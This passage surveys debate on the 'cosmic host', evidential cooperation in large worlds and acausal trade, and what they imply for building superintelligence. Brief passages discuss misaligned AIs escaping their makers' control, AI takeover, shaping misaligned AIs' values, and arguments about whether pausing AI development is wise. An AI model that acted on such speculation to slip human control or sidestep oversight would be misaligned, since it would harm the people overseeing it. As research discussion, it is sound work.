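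Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because it could exist in many ways. A very large universe would almost certainly contain advanced civilizations somewhere. If our world is a simulation, somebody is running it. Many religions describe a being that would qualify. Humans might also create a member of the host by building a superintelligence.

The many-worlds interpretation could raise the odds that we are simulated. Suppose a fair quantum coin toss determines whether a simulator arises, and any simulator that arises runs a vast number of simulations. If only one outcome of the toss occurs, there is about a 50% chance that we are simulated. If both occur in separate branches, nearly everyone in our position is simulated. This result depends on a disputed assumption about how to reason from one's own existence. Bostrom also doubts that it makes any immediate practical difference to someone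 who values all branches impartially.

The host may care about places it can't reach or chooses not to control, perhaps because it is benevolent. Or one member might want us to act in a certain way because another member models our behavior and responds to it. The host could then influence us indirectly by making its actions in its own territory depend on what it expects us to do in ours.

Cosmic norms are standards of conduct that such beings might share and expect others to follow. Bostrom suggests that they could form because advanced beings come to want similar things. Societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves might converge on the same values, and even misaligned AIs might all be misaligned in the same direction. Beings who still disagree could agree on norms by meeting or by modelling one another's choices. Even parties in conflict can want the same constraint.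 For example, two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would make them stop.

We would have a selfish reason to follow such norms if the host's treatment of us depended on it. Bostrom also sees moral reasons. He compares our situation to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train, where someone should leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if she is strong enough to close it. Cosmic norms might also partly determine whether acts are right or wrong. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's wishes, beings who know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about morality.

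Bostrom recommends that any superintelligence we build be a good cosmic citizen. It would cooperate broadly, respect the host's preferences and contribute to the welfare of others without being pushy. It could probably keep some resources for its own purposes, and might help settle conflicts among the host's members. It would have some say in the norms, but it wouldn't decide how much. Influence might be allocated by civilization, by energy or by seniority, and we shouldn't insist on the system we like most. Bostrom adds that the norms might cover how a civilization reaches superintelligence as well as what it finally builds.

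We can infer more from this about the right attitude than about what to do. Even if we want to follow distant civilizations' norms, we still have to find out what they are, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better at that than we are.

### Would the host want us to hurry?

This is one reason Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence. Humans know little about cosmic norms, have little motivation to follow them, and can do almost nothing beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence might be willing to follow the norms and would be far more able to act on them. If it were fully devoted to the host's wishes, it would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. But a quarrelsome superintelligence might be worse for the host than having none.

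His more contested suggestion is that the host may dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. During a delay, humans might destroy themselves with new weapons, or a regime might use AI censorship and lie detectors to impose its views on everyone forever. He is less concerned about the delay itself, because a century matters little on an astronomical timescale.

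Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer with a year's lead over its rivals stops to check its safety measures. This pause is self-limiting because the rivals eventually catch up. In the second, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban all advanced AI models. Bostrom thinks this pause is more likely to become permanent, because public opposition may harden and the agencies that enforce the ban may gain power while it lasts.

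The conclusion also depends on how a delay affects the AI's character, and Bostrom finds it very unclear whether the effect would be good or bad. More time would probably help people solve the alignment problem. But if computing power accumulates in the meantime, AI might advance more explosively when development resumes, which could make alignment harder.

It is also unclear whether the host would want the AI to share human values. Bostrom thinks the host may care less about what an AI wants than about how cooperative it is, which depends partly on how easily the AI is satisfied. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies. If misaligned AIs tend to be greedier, the host has reason to hope that we solve alignment. But if nearly all misaligned AIs have the same goal, and AIs with that goal make up most of the host, it may prefer that we fail.

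A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose the host values a cooperative superintelligence at 1, and values both a self-absorbed but harmless one and none at all at 0. Without a delay, there is a 95% chance that someone builds superintelligence and a 50% chance that it is then cooperative, so the expected value is 0.475. Suppose a delay reduces the chance that it is built to 85%. The host should still prefer the delay if it raises the chance that a superintelligence, once built, is cooperative to at least 56%, because 0.85 × 0.56 is slightly more than 0.475. If an uncooperative AI would harm the host, an even smaller improvement is enough.

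So the argument is a reason against delays that don't improve safety and might never end. It gives little reason to skip a pause that makes a good outcome substantially more likely. Bostrom allows that the host may want us to solve alignment if this doesn't greatly increase the risk that we never build superintelligence.

### Civilizations that hide, sleep or don't care

One critic, writing in March 2026, arranges the assumptions behind the cosmic host as a ladder, on which each rung depends on those below it:

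1. Advanced aliens and AIs are rational in some sense that we can reason about.
2. At least some of them can coordinate across vast distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens on a cosmic scale.
4. Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

Even fairly plausible assumptions become doubtful in combination. If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five hold. These numbers are only illustrative, but Bostrom's case for the existence of a host mostly concerns whether powerful beings exist at all, and the five assumptions go beyond that.

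The critic then considers three ways norms could arise. Civilizations that meet could develop them much as countries do, but signals between them might take thousands of years, and each could check the other's conduct only near their shared border. A powerful civilization might instead influence regions it doesn't govern, if influence takes fewer resources than conquest. But a rule that holds only because the stronger side can easily impose it is domination rather than a norm. It gives the weaker side prudential reasons to comply, but hardly moral ones. Finally, civilizations that never meet could adopt matching policies by modelling one another. This route is the most speculative and works only if their decisions are similar enough.

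Many powerful civilizations might take no part in acausal trade. Some might hide for fear of being attacked if they reveal themselves. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2018 that others might sleep for billions of years, until the universe is cold enough for computers to run more efficiently. The futurist John Smart suggests that advanced civilizations avoid sending messages because these would make younger civilizations too much alike. Others may not care what happens elsewhere.

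Armstrong and Sandberg also give a reason to expect some expansion. Even if a civilization as a whole prefers to stay at home, a small group within it may colonize other galaxies once doing so takes few enough resources. A host could therefore exist even if most civilizations are quiet. But it would then represent only those inclined to expand, and it is hard to see why their preferences should have special moral authority. A civilization that woke after a billion years might reject whatever they had agreed on.

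We may also be so early that no host exists yet. In that case, nobody has set norms for us to follow, and the critic suggests we avoid destroying ourselves or closing off options.

The critic does offer a short list of norms that very different minds might share: keeping their beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being whose welfare matters, treating extreme suffering as especially urgent, cooperating with others to the extent that their decisions are linked, and avoiding irreversible steps. Like Critch's norms, these are mostly what thoughtful people already recommend.

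### Building AI that gets on with others

The most common practical proposal is to make future AIs cooperative towards other value systems. Chi and Aldred consider this the main implication of ECL and apply it to both aligned and misaligned AIs. An AI that doesn't care what humans want may still control a large part of the universe, and distant civilizations would prefer it to be willing to trade. If other civilizations take the same precaution, some of the AIs that escape their control will do something to promote our values.

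Chi and Aldred's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a list of objections and replies, describes this in terms of a reference class. This is the set of agents whose decision situations are similar enough to one's own that one's choice is evidence about theirs. By working on cooperative AI, we join the class of civilizations that try to cooperate, which is evidence that others do too. Not all of them will succeed, but all benefit from those that do. The effort has to be genuine, for the same reason that pretending to cooperate fails.

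Finnveden suggests in *Implications of ECL* that a misaligned AI of this kind might also treat humans better, giving us a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing us. ECL would motivate this only if some distant agents cared specifically about preserving civilizations like ours, more than about other uses of the same resources.

Even if developers can't choose a misaligned AI's goals, they could try to influence its values. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, wants them to steer it away from spite, a desire to make others worse off, and from values that rule out compromise. They could also aim for what some researchers call porous values, which make mutually beneficial trades easier. In a comment on the list of objections, Chi gives the example of an AI whose goals have diminishing returns. Once it has a lot of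 what it wants, it loses little by using some resources for others.

Finnveden warns that trying to improve misaligned AIs for the benefit of distant ones is "very gnarly", and that it is difficult to tell even whether a given change would help or harm. However, Bostrom's concern about quarrelsome superintelligences and Finnveden's about spiteful ones both support avoiding spite in AIs, which seems a safe choice whether or not anyone distant is interested.

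In *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen worry that ordinary training will push AIs towards causal decision theory without anyone choosing it. Training several AIs by trial and error in shared environments usually has this effect. An AI that follows causal decision theory would also want its successors to follow it, so if the theory is a mistake, greater intelligence might not correct it. The team has published a test of how well language models reason about decision theory and which theories they favour. In one planned experiment, they would train models on games like the prisoner's dilemma to see whether the models' stated opinions about decision theory change.

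Some of this could be useful in everyday life. For example, a language model advising millions of people could check whether it would be bad if every copy of it gave the same advice. The team also wants AIs to have ways of bargaining that limit the damage when negotiations fail. More recently, it has focused on measuring and improving how well models reason about philosophical questions that have no answer key.

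A commenter on Chi and Aldred's list preferred making AIs philosophically competent and letting them work out decision theory, since humans are unlikely to settle it in time. Chi largely agreed. Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the team, praised its members but thought they might well make no progress, and that any progress might not be helpful on balance.

### Other people's values, and the AIs in training

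ECL also affects how people should treat those who disagree with them. Finnveden imagines a supporter of faction A who can either fight faction B for influence or spend the same effort on something that both factions want. On some distant planet, a supporter of B probably faces the same choice. If the supporter of A chooses the shared goal, A loses a little influence here, but that choice is evidence that B's supporters elsewhere are making the same concession to A.

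Finnveden's main example involves people who want the far future to contain as much good as possible and people who mainly want to prevent suffering in it. Each group should help the other when it can do so at little sacrifice to its own goals, and avoid projects that would set the other back badly. Finnveden guesses that a person's decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about what people with different values will decide as about what people with the same values will decide. From this, Finnveden tentatively concludes that each group should give the other's values at least 10% as much weight as its own.

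Chi and Aldred similarly recommend a more pluralistic approach to morality, but they don't say how far to take it. Suffering may deserve extra weight because more civilizations agree about it. Suppose ten times as many agents share our idea of suffering as share our idea of a good future, but our decisions are only half as closely linked to theirs. On Finnveden's reckoning, the value of work to reduce suffering then rises fivefold relative to work towards our particular vision.

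Caring about alien values also makes human extinction slightly less bad, since aliens might settle some of the space we would have used. Finnveden roughly estimates that a third of that space would stay empty if no one from Earth settled it, and that there is a one in three chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth. On these estimates, about a tenth of the space would go unused if we died out. So even someone who valued alien goals as highly as human ones should think preventing extinction at least a tenth as important as someone who valued only human goals would. Finnveden doubts that ECL would reduce the importance of preventing either extinction or an AI takeover by even half.

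The AIs that humans are now training may also have a claim to our generosity. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests as a rule of thumb being nice to those who would have been nice to you if your situations had been reversed. AIs in training are largely in our power, and similar AIs may one day have power over us. Chi finds it confusing whether ECL makes it extremely important to treat these AIs well, but leans towards thinking that it doesn't. People who believe that AIs may have welfare already have a more direct reason to treat them decently.

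### How much is this worth?

Three researchers have put numbers on the importance of ECL. All three are personal guesses, and they measure different things.

Finnveden's is the only one with a published derivation. It concerns work that benefits distant civilizations in general, such as making misaligned AI more cooperative, and estimates how much more valuable ECL makes this work than it would otherwise be. Let f be how much we already value a benefit to a random civilization, as a fraction of how much we value the same benefit to our own values. Let a be our average influence over other civilizations' decisions, giving more weight to those whose values overlap with ours, and b the same average giving more weight to those whose values don't. Finnveden finds that ECL multiplies the value of the work by

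1 + ((1 − f) / f) × (b / a).

To estimate f, Finnveden supposes a one in three chance of ending up with simple values that a third of evolved civilizations share, and a two in three chance of ending up with complex ones, in which case a benefit to them is worth 10% as much as a benefit to us. That makes f about 18%. Finnveden feels "pretty clueless" about b/a and guesses one third. The first row of this table uses those inputs, and the others are illustrations of what happens when they change:

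| Value we already place on others' benefits (f) | Relative influence over those with other values (b/a) | ECL multiplies the value by |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1/3 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1/3 | 7.3 |
| 18% | 1/10 | 1.5 |

Finnveden calls the inputs "terrible" and expects that more thought would lead to a factor between 1.5 and 10. The factor is largest for people who would otherwise care little about aliens, because their views could change the most. Even a factor of 10 wouldn't show that the work is worth doing, because the value it multiplies could be tiny. The calculation excludes distant misaligned AIs, but Finnveden thinks including them would at most double the result.

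Christiano guesses that learning everything we need to know about ECL would be worth 5% to 10% as much as learning everything we need to know about AI alignment. He bases this on two other guesses, that building the kind of AI ECL recommends would be 20% as good as building an aligned one, and that it would be 20% as tractable. Their product is 4%, slightly below his range, but he later said that both 20% figures seemed too low, which would raise the product.

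Oesterheld estimates how much acting on ECL is worth by his own values. He would be indifferent between a universe where everyone in his reference class acts on ECL and one where nobody in it does but those who share his values have 1.5 to 5 times as many resources. Even a factor of 1.5 would be a large gain, but the gain depends on agents with other values deciding as he does.

Chi and Aldred mention unpublished work arguing that civilizations have such different options that ECL is irrelevant in practice. They reply that civilizations can still share the general choice of whether to commit to helping. A commenter was unconvinced, because helping a stranger in a particular situation may be evidence only about others in the same situation, and not about who made a general commitment long before. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023, argues that ECL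 shouldn't change which problems people work on. Its author no longer stands by all of it and considers DiGiovanni's later critique a better statement of the same case.

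## Can conduct now make a civilization recognisable as a trading partner?

Most of the actions proposed so far, such as building cooperative AIs and being generous to other value systems, take place before anyone knows whether humanity survives. They could matter to distant partners by providing evidence about what similar civilizations do, by leaving a record others use to predict our later behavior, or by shaping our successors.

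The evidence our conduct provides about similar civilizations doesn't depend on whether it changes our AI successors. Suppose people try hard to make their AIs willing to compromise with other values, and fail. The attempt is still evidence that similar civilizations tried, and an observer might still count it in our favour. If the AIs instead turned out cooperative by accident, partners could trade with them, though nobody's good conduct would be responsible. Conduct affects successors through ordinary cause and effect, which matters mainly to whether these questions can wait.

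### Joining the civilizations that try

Chi and Aldred give the best argument that present conduct matters as evidence. By trying to build cooperative AIs, we join the reference class of civilizations that try, and we can gain from the others' successes even if our own attempt fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effort takes 1 unit of value, that one effort in ten succeeds, and that each success eventually produces 30 units for other civilizations. That is an average of 3 units per effort. If the successful AIs spread their help evenly over all civilizations, including those that never tried, we receive some help whatever we do. Trying then benefits us only through what it implies about others. If it makes each of them more likely to try by a probability r, we can expect 3r more units of help, so trying is worthwhile when r is above 1/3. (The full condition for evidential cooperation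 also subtracts what like-minded civilizations give up.)

If the successful AIs help only civilizations that tried, each civilization that tried can expect 3 units and the others get nothing. Trying is then worthwhile even when r is zero, as long as another civilization also tries. But the AIs would need some way to tell who had tried, so this version works only if we have a recognisable record.

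The effort has to be genuine, because a half-hearted attempt is mostly evidence that others are making half-hearted attempts too. Suppose a token effort takes 0.1 units but succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. The average help per effort is then 0.03 units, so a class of civilizations that all make token efforts puts in more than it gets back. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that effort comes in degrees, so the civilizations that try do not form a single class.

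This argument is attractive partly because it concerns civilizations at roughly our own stage. The superintelligences that help us do so because of how their makers built them, so our choice doesn't have to be evidence about what a superintelligence decides. The argument is harder to make if mature civilizations decide afresh whether to help young ones.

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* considers how agents in such different positions might still make the same decision. Each could follow a general procedure: look for a joint policy that everyone expects to be better than pursuing only their own values, then do their part in it. The procedure doesn't refer to anyone's particular circumstances, so the choice to follow it might be much the same for everybody. But humans could follow only a crude version. Finnveden raises two questions that nobody has answered: whether a good-faith approximation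 is evidence that far more advanced agents follow the real procedure, and whether those agents might change it a great deal on reflection.

Even if the procedure works, both sides must expect to gain from it. In Finnveden's example, many civilizations want paperclips and many others want staples. The paperclip makers can produce 6 staples for every paperclip they give up, while the staple makers can produce only 1 paperclip for every staple. Each civilization thinks its choice shifts the probability that any other civilization makes the same choice, by 20 percentage points if the two share the same goal and by 10 if they don't. For each side, divide the influence over the other side by the influence over its own, which gives 1/2. If at least one side can adjust how much it helps, a deal that benefits both exists when

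1/2 × 1/2 × 6 × 1 > 1.

The left-hand side is 1.5, so they can trade. Now suppose one side consists of young civilizations and the other of mature ones, and the mature ones think their choices are 20 times stronger evidence about one another's choices than about those of the young. The second fraction falls to 1/20 and the product to 0.15, so no deal is possible. A deal would become possible if, for example, either side could help the other about seven times as efficiently. DiGiovanni's doubts about evidential cooperation apply most directly to humans and early AIs, though DiGiovanni thinks such cooperation probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either.

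### Can a civilization commit its later self?

Chi and Aldred hope that a general commitment to helping can avoid the problem that agents face different circumstances. They are optimistic that many kinds of agents would think of this idea, that agents can make such a commitment, and that they are all in fairly similar situations when deciding whether to make it.

The commenter who was unconvinced by this argues that intending to do something isn't the same as making one's later self do it. A woman might resolve this year to help other value systems and, ten years later, have a chance to do something much better for many other values than for her own. She might then reason that doing it makes it true that her younger self was committed, which would be evidence that others committed themselves too. The commenter thinks this is probably a mistake, because she is making a new decision in a particular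 situation and knows that it doesn't follow automatically from her resolution. Her choice therefore gives her no further evidence about who made general resolutions ten years earlier.

She could try to change herself now, perhaps by spending time in communities with other values until she came to share some of them. The commenter would be wary of making irreversible changes because of a complicated philosophical argument that might be wrong. An ideal agent could arrange for its old values to return if it found a flaw in the argument, but people can't. Joining a particular community is also a more unusual decision than committing to help in general, so fewer distant agents face a similar one. Joining might also still leave her far from fully committed.

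A useful commitment has to be general enough for very different agents to share and specific enough to change what someone later does, and these requirements conflict. Finnveden suggests some intermediate resolutions, such as avoiding actions that do a lot of harm to other value systems. The objection is strongest against private resolutions. A civilization that builds a disposition into its AIs has done more than form an intention, but how it does so will be peculiar to that civilization, and most of the benefit then comes from what the AIs do.

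Another commenter saw a problem with the reasoning itself. Suppose you and a stranger were alike until you accepted the argument for evidential cooperation and the stranger didn't. Your accepting it may be what stops your decisions from matching. The two of you have to remain similar after you have both thought about the argument.

### Would they have been nice to you?

Christiano's rule of being nice to those who would have been nice to you also gives a powerful civilization a reason to care what a weak one is like, even if the weak one has nothing to trade.

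Christiano starts from the ordinary golden rule. He wants to help very poor people and animals in factory farms, who can do little for him in return, largely because he would want help if he were in their position. He has similar intuitions about aliens. If they came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as we do, he would find the case for being nice to them extremely compelling. Since real aliens would differ from us in unknown ways, he finds the actual situation very confusing.

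The rule is stricter than kindness because it also depends on how the recipient would have behaved. Christiano illustrates this with a plan he calls implausible. A civilization that is afraid to build its own AI simulates the evolution of another civilization and hands its world over to the simulated people. If everyone did this, civilizations would swap worlds and avoid the danger. But a selfish civilization could keep its own world and also receive another. The simulators therefore test the simulated people first and release only those who would have given up control in the simulators' place.

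A commenter added that the recipients must be selective too. A civilization that would hand its world to anybody is no better a choice than a random one, because a random one would end up with the world. Under the rule, an ideal partner is generous but checks whom it helps. A record of helping everyone would be evidence of generosity but not of selectivity.

Someone else asked whether people who care about aliens for their own sake and also follow an updateless decision theory might count the same reason twice and end up too nice. Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition that comes before any clear division between values and decision theory. If decision theory turned out to explain the intuition, the intuition would be weaker evidence about what we value.

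The rule is hard to apply because nobody has seen the weak civilization act in the powerful one's position. The closest available evidence may be how the weak civilization treats those already in its power, such as animals or the AIs it is training.

### What a record could tell a partner

Suppose a potential partner thinks that 20% of civilizations at our stage will later honour bargains they could safely break. It also thinks that 60% of those civilizations make sacrifices such as giving up an important advantage to keep a promise, compared with 30% of the others. Of every 1,000 civilizations, 120 of the 200 that honour bargains make such a sacrifice, and so do 240 of the 800 that don't. A civilization that makes one therefore has a one in three chance (120 in 360) of being one that honours bargains.

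Now suppose that 90% of the trustworthy civilizations and 85% of the others declare that they would honour bargains. The declaration requires no sacrifice, and it raises the partner's estimate only to about 21%.

| What the partner considers | Estimate if a civilization does it | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A costly act (60% against 30%) | 33% | 13% |
| A declaration (90% against 85%) | 21% | 14% |

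Almost every civilization would declare that it honours bargains, so staying silent would lower a partner's estimate of the chance that we honour ours by more than a declaration would raise it. If helping us takes 1 unit of resources and an honoured bargain returns 4, the partner should help when that estimate is above 25%. In this example, an act that requires sacrifice would raise the estimate enough to secure the partner's help, but a declaration would not. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which acts, if any, distinguish civilizations this well.

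A distant partner can't see what we do, so it has to work out how civilizations that act in a certain way usually turn out, and decide whether to help that kind of civilization. Christiano has a game that shows how this differs from cooperation by similarity. Two civilizations glimpse each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. One person from each must choose between accepting a 1% risk of death (cooperating) and imposing a 2% risk on the other player (defecting). Let K be how much a player values the other's survival relative to her own. Let C be how much her cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates because they think alike, and R how much it raises that probability because the other player predicts her choice and responds to it. She should cooperate if 2% × (K + C + R) is greater than 1%, or

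K + C + R > 0.5.

A good record works through R. Christiano doubts that R alone gives players like us much reason to cooperate, because humans have no technology for making the predictions it relies on. But he thinks even a poor predictor can matter when many civilizations look alike to it. Suppose the other player can tell only that we are one of a group of 1,000 civilizations. If one more member cooperates, an accurate predictor raises its estimate of each member's chance of cooperating by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a member that acts independently barely improves its own reputation. If its choice also makes each of the other 999 members 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate, the estimate for each member rises by about 10 points.

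If a distant partner can read a civilization's record only roughly, that civilization shares its reputation with others that resemble it. Improving that reputation depends on the same correlations as evidential cooperation. Someone who cares mostly about herself has little reason to contribute, since the benefits go to everyone who resembles her. The argument also assumes that the partner's beliefs about the group are accurate, which Christiano considers the shakiest step. He says there is a good chance the whole picture is wrong.

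Bostrom gives a different reason why others might judge our conduct. Cosmic norms might extend to attitudes and ways of reasoning, so the host might examine how we reached a decision as well as what we decided. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong in itself to approach the host with a "hard maximizing mindset", and adds that "Game theory may be morally suspect."

He suggests this without arguing for it at length. If it is right, behaving well in order to look like a good trading partner may be the wrong sort of good behavior. The act also becomes weaker evidence once untrustworthy civilizations learn that partners look for it, because they can perform it too. If the share of them that perform it rises from 30% to 55%, the act raises the partner's estimate only to 21%, no more than a declaration would.

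In *Acausal Now*, Christopher King suggests that people start practising acausal trade now. Humans could build things aliens might like, such as giant cubes, and sell certificates for having done so, which aliens might buy if they ever made contact. For aliens we never meet, King proposes bargaining through fiction, and promises half of any money the post earns to a fictional sales agent. A commenter replied that this isn't trade, since the character's decisions don't depend on accurately predicting King's. King would presumably keep the promise out of honesty or for fun. A trading partner would hope to find a habit of keeping promises that nobody can enforce, but a joke promise that is unlikely ever to fall due is only slightly better evidence of that habit than a declaration.

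### Would anyone examine our youth?

A partner that can inspect our distant descendants, or the AI that acts for them, may have no use for the record of our earlier conduct. Suppose the inspection gives a result that is 1,000 times as likely for a trustworthy civilization as for an untrustworthy one. A partner that starts with a 20% estimate that our civilization is trustworthy ends up at 99.6%. If our earlier conduct had already raised that estimate to 33%, the partner ends up at 99.8%, which is only 0.2 percentage points higher.

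Bostrom allows that the host may care much more about what a later, better-informed humanity does, in which case it might be happy for us to leave most decisions until then. But this assumes that our successors will be willing to follow cosmic norms. If self-interest is enough to make anyone follow these norms, better-informed successors probably will. If following them takes moral motivation, our successors may not, and the host would have reason to care whether we are steering towards successors who have that motivation. Our conduct would then matter because of its effect on our successors, however, and a good reputation would add little.

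A better reply is that a young civilization may be easier to model than its descendants. Christiano thinks a simulator could learn a lot by watching many individuals and small groups make the most relevant decisions, without simulating more than 100,000 people at once. But a commenter pointed out that once a civilization starts handing its thinking over to AIs, a simulator can't run it forward without much more computing power and has to extrapolate. A partner with limited computing power might therefore rely on how a civilization behaved just before that point. This reply doesn't apply to partners that can predict superintelligences directly, and those partners may have the most to offer.

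Leaving a detailed record of our conduct also has a drawback. A superintelligence that knows everything we did can't expect to gain our cooperation by helping us, just as Bob couldn't expect to influence Alice once he had worked out what she would do. Chi and Aldred suggest that updatelessness might solve this. Without it, a detailed record may help us with partners who reward good conduct, but remove the reason for others to help us because they are similar to us.

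### Whose conduct is it?

A civilization is made up of many agents, and a few people may be responsible for its best acts. Suppose five AI developers are equally likely to end up controlling the future, and a partner thinks each has a 20% chance of honouring bargains. If one developer somehow proves that it certainly would, the civilization's chance rises only to 36%, because one of the other four will probably be in control.

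A good record may also be due to luck. With the figures used earlier, a second sacrifice would raise the partner's estimate from 33% to 50%, but only if it were independent of the first. If both happened because the same unusually principled person was in charge, the second would add little or nothing. A partner that can simulate many versions of our history can see how often civilizations like ours behave well, so one exceptional leader or one scandal in our version wouldn't change its estimate much.

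This weakens the case for heroic gestures more than the case for good institutions. A law or treaty that many people uphold for decades is better evidence about a civilization than one person's courage. Small groups can still have an evidential reason to behave well, since their decisions may be evidence about what similar groups elsewhere do, even if they are weak evidence about their neighbours. But their expected gain depends on how much influence those other groups have over their own civilizations.

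### Conduct under danger

A civilization in danger has more to gain than a safe one by breaking promises, seizing advantages and mistreating those who can't retaliate. If it behaves well anyway, a partner learns more about what it is likely to do when a bargain becomes inconvenient than it would from good behavior in safety.

*The Early Christian Strategy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how early Christians gave charity to pagans as well as to one another, and helped nurse pagans during a plague, when nursing carried a high risk of infection and death. Even the emperor Julian, an enemy of Christianity, admitted that they supported the pagan poor, so their generosity to outsiders evidently made an impression on someone who had reason to deny it. But Julian's remark concerns charity rather than nursing, and he could observe Christians directly, while a distant civilization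 can't observe us that way.

Danger doesn't always make conduct more revealing, as these invented figures show. The partner again starts with an estimate of 20%.

| Conduct | Trustworthy civilizations that do it | Others that do it | Partner's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a promise when safe | 90% | 75% | 23% |
| Keeps a promise at serious risk to itself | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| Keeps a promise when panic is nearly universal | 10% | 8% | 24% |
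| Promises a future reward while expecting to die | 95% | 90% | 21% |

Conduct under serious risk is informative in the second row because the risk deters untrustworthy civilizations from keeping their promises more than it deters trustworthy ones. In a panic, almost every civilization breaks its promises, and the few that don't may just have been lucky enough to stay calm. A partner that saw us break our promises in a panic would lower its estimate of our trustworthiness only slightly, to just under 20%.

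A civilization that expects to die gives up almost nothing by promising part of its future to whoever might save it, so honest and dishonest civilizations will both make that promise. Fear may also produce real generosity that disappears once the danger has passed, and a partner mostly wants to know how our descendants will behave when they are rich and safe. So sacrifices that people make while they still have a good chance of surviving are probably more convincing than anything they offer once they expect to die.

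The sacrifices that reveal most about a civilization's trustworthiness may also make it less likely to survive. Suppose keeping a promise lowers a civilization's chance of survival from 50% to 40%, but raises a partner's estimate of its trustworthiness from 20% to 45%. The partner's chance of having a surviving, trustworthy counterpart rises from 10% to 18%, so it should prefer a civilization that keeps the promise. But that civilization has accepted a lower chance of survival for a better reputation with partners who may not exist. This would be worthwhile only if it expected an enormous benefit from them or had good reasons of its own to keep the promise.

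## Can these questions wait until the risk period ends?

Many people who take acausal cooperation seriously think a civilization can gain the cooperation of distant partners later, when it is safe. If it can, it has little reason to risk its survival for their sake now. These people think we should concentrate on surviving and leave questions about acausal cooperation to our descendants, or to the AIs that advise them.

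### The case for waiting

Finnveden gives two reasons why later actors will be better placed than we are. They will know far more about which value systems exist elsewhere, and they will be deciding what to do with whole galaxies, which is when the wishes of distant civilizations matter most. Finnveden is therefore inclined to postpone most questions about what humanity should eventually do.

Knowing more can be worth a long wait. Suppose we could spend resources on one of ten projects, and distant civilizations would value only one of them. If we choose now, we have a 10% chance of picking the right one. If our descendants will be able to tell which it is, waiting is better as long as there is more than a 10% chance that they will exist and still want to help.

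Decision theory also isn't developed enough to guide such choices. In a comment on Chi and Aldred's list of objections, Wei Dai doubted that humans would solve it in time, because many problems remain open and research is slow. Dai would not be comfortable with an AI using a decision theory specified by humans to decide whether to take part in ECL, let alone how. Dai thought it would be better to make AIs competent in philosophy and let them solve decision theory before they make such a major choice.

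In 2023 Dai wrote that updateless decision theory had replaced one major open problem with "a whole bunch more" and might not be on the right track. Even people who are confident about the right family of theories share some of this caution. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, part of a 2026 debate about whether to give Anthropic's model Claude a decision theory, says that telling Claude to follow functional decision theory exactly would probably be "dangerously suboptimal". It suggests explaining to Claude what a good theory should get right instead.

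The simplest argument for waiting is that a civilization wiped out by AI cannot trade, however well it understood acausal trade. Anything that makes survival more likely therefore also makes later cooperation more likely. Most people who could work on these questions could work on AI safety instead.

Thinking about these questions too early might even do harm. Finnveden worries that people who believe they are in a commitment race will make unwise commitments. An AI that worked out too soon exactly what a distant civilization does might also lose its influence over that civilization. Finnveden suggests it could be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent.

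But Finnveden also thinks careful study might reduce these dangers. A premature commitment is rather uncooperative, because it is a gamble that may leave everyone worse off, so people who understood ECL might be less tempted to make one. The danger of early mistakes is therefore more a reason to be careful about who studies these questions and how than a reason not to study them.

### How the chance could be lost

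Waiting works only if somebody later takes up the questions. Chi and Aldred describe three ways waiting could fail. A misaligned AI might take over. Humans might keep control of the AI but not want it to consider ECL. Or the AI might share our values and still make grave errors, because ideas about distant civilizations are so unlike anything in its training. These errors would be hard to notice, since no experiment would reveal them.

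Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. If it keeps control, there is a 25% chance that those in charge aren't interested in these questions. If they are interested, there is a one in three chance that their AI gets the subject badly wrong. The chance that the questions get a proper answer is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 2/3, or 40%. That is far above the 10% needed to justify waiting in the example of the ten projects, but it could be much higher.

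Dai's proposal mainly addresses the last of these failures. A misaligned AI that was excellent at philosophy would solve decision theory and use the answer to pursue its own goals, and people with an excellent AI adviser could still choose not to consult it.

Bostrom suggests that we could preserve our resources, and our willingness to use them for moral ends, until we know more about what the cosmic host wants. But waiting assumes that our successors will be disposed to follow cosmic norms, and a superintelligence could fully understand the moral reasons for following them without being moved by them. If a civilization loses that willingness, it has given up the choice it meant to postpone, even if it still has its resources.

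Chi mentions the less obvious danger that an AI unaware of ECL might do something that makes its decisions less correlated with those of other agents, and so lose some of its influence over them. Telling AIs about ECL early might prevent this. Chi allows that the correlations may not work that way, or that the loss may be tiny.

In reply to Dai, Chi agreed with much of the case for competence and admitted that a lack of exciting proposals was partly why Chi wasn't working on ECL full time. Chi also warned against drawing strong conclusions from that lack, since nobody had great ideas about how to align AIs when alignment research began.

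### Do capable reasoners end up in the same place?

Chi and Aldred say that the case for acting early is most plausible if views about decision theory do not converge. Conclusions about ECL would then depend on a reasoner's starting point, so an accident of training this decade could permanently determine how our descendants treat distant civilizations. But if every sufficiently capable reasoner reaches the same conclusions whatever it believed at first, it hardly matters which theory the first powerful AIs favour. Most of the disagreement about waiting is about whether views will converge.

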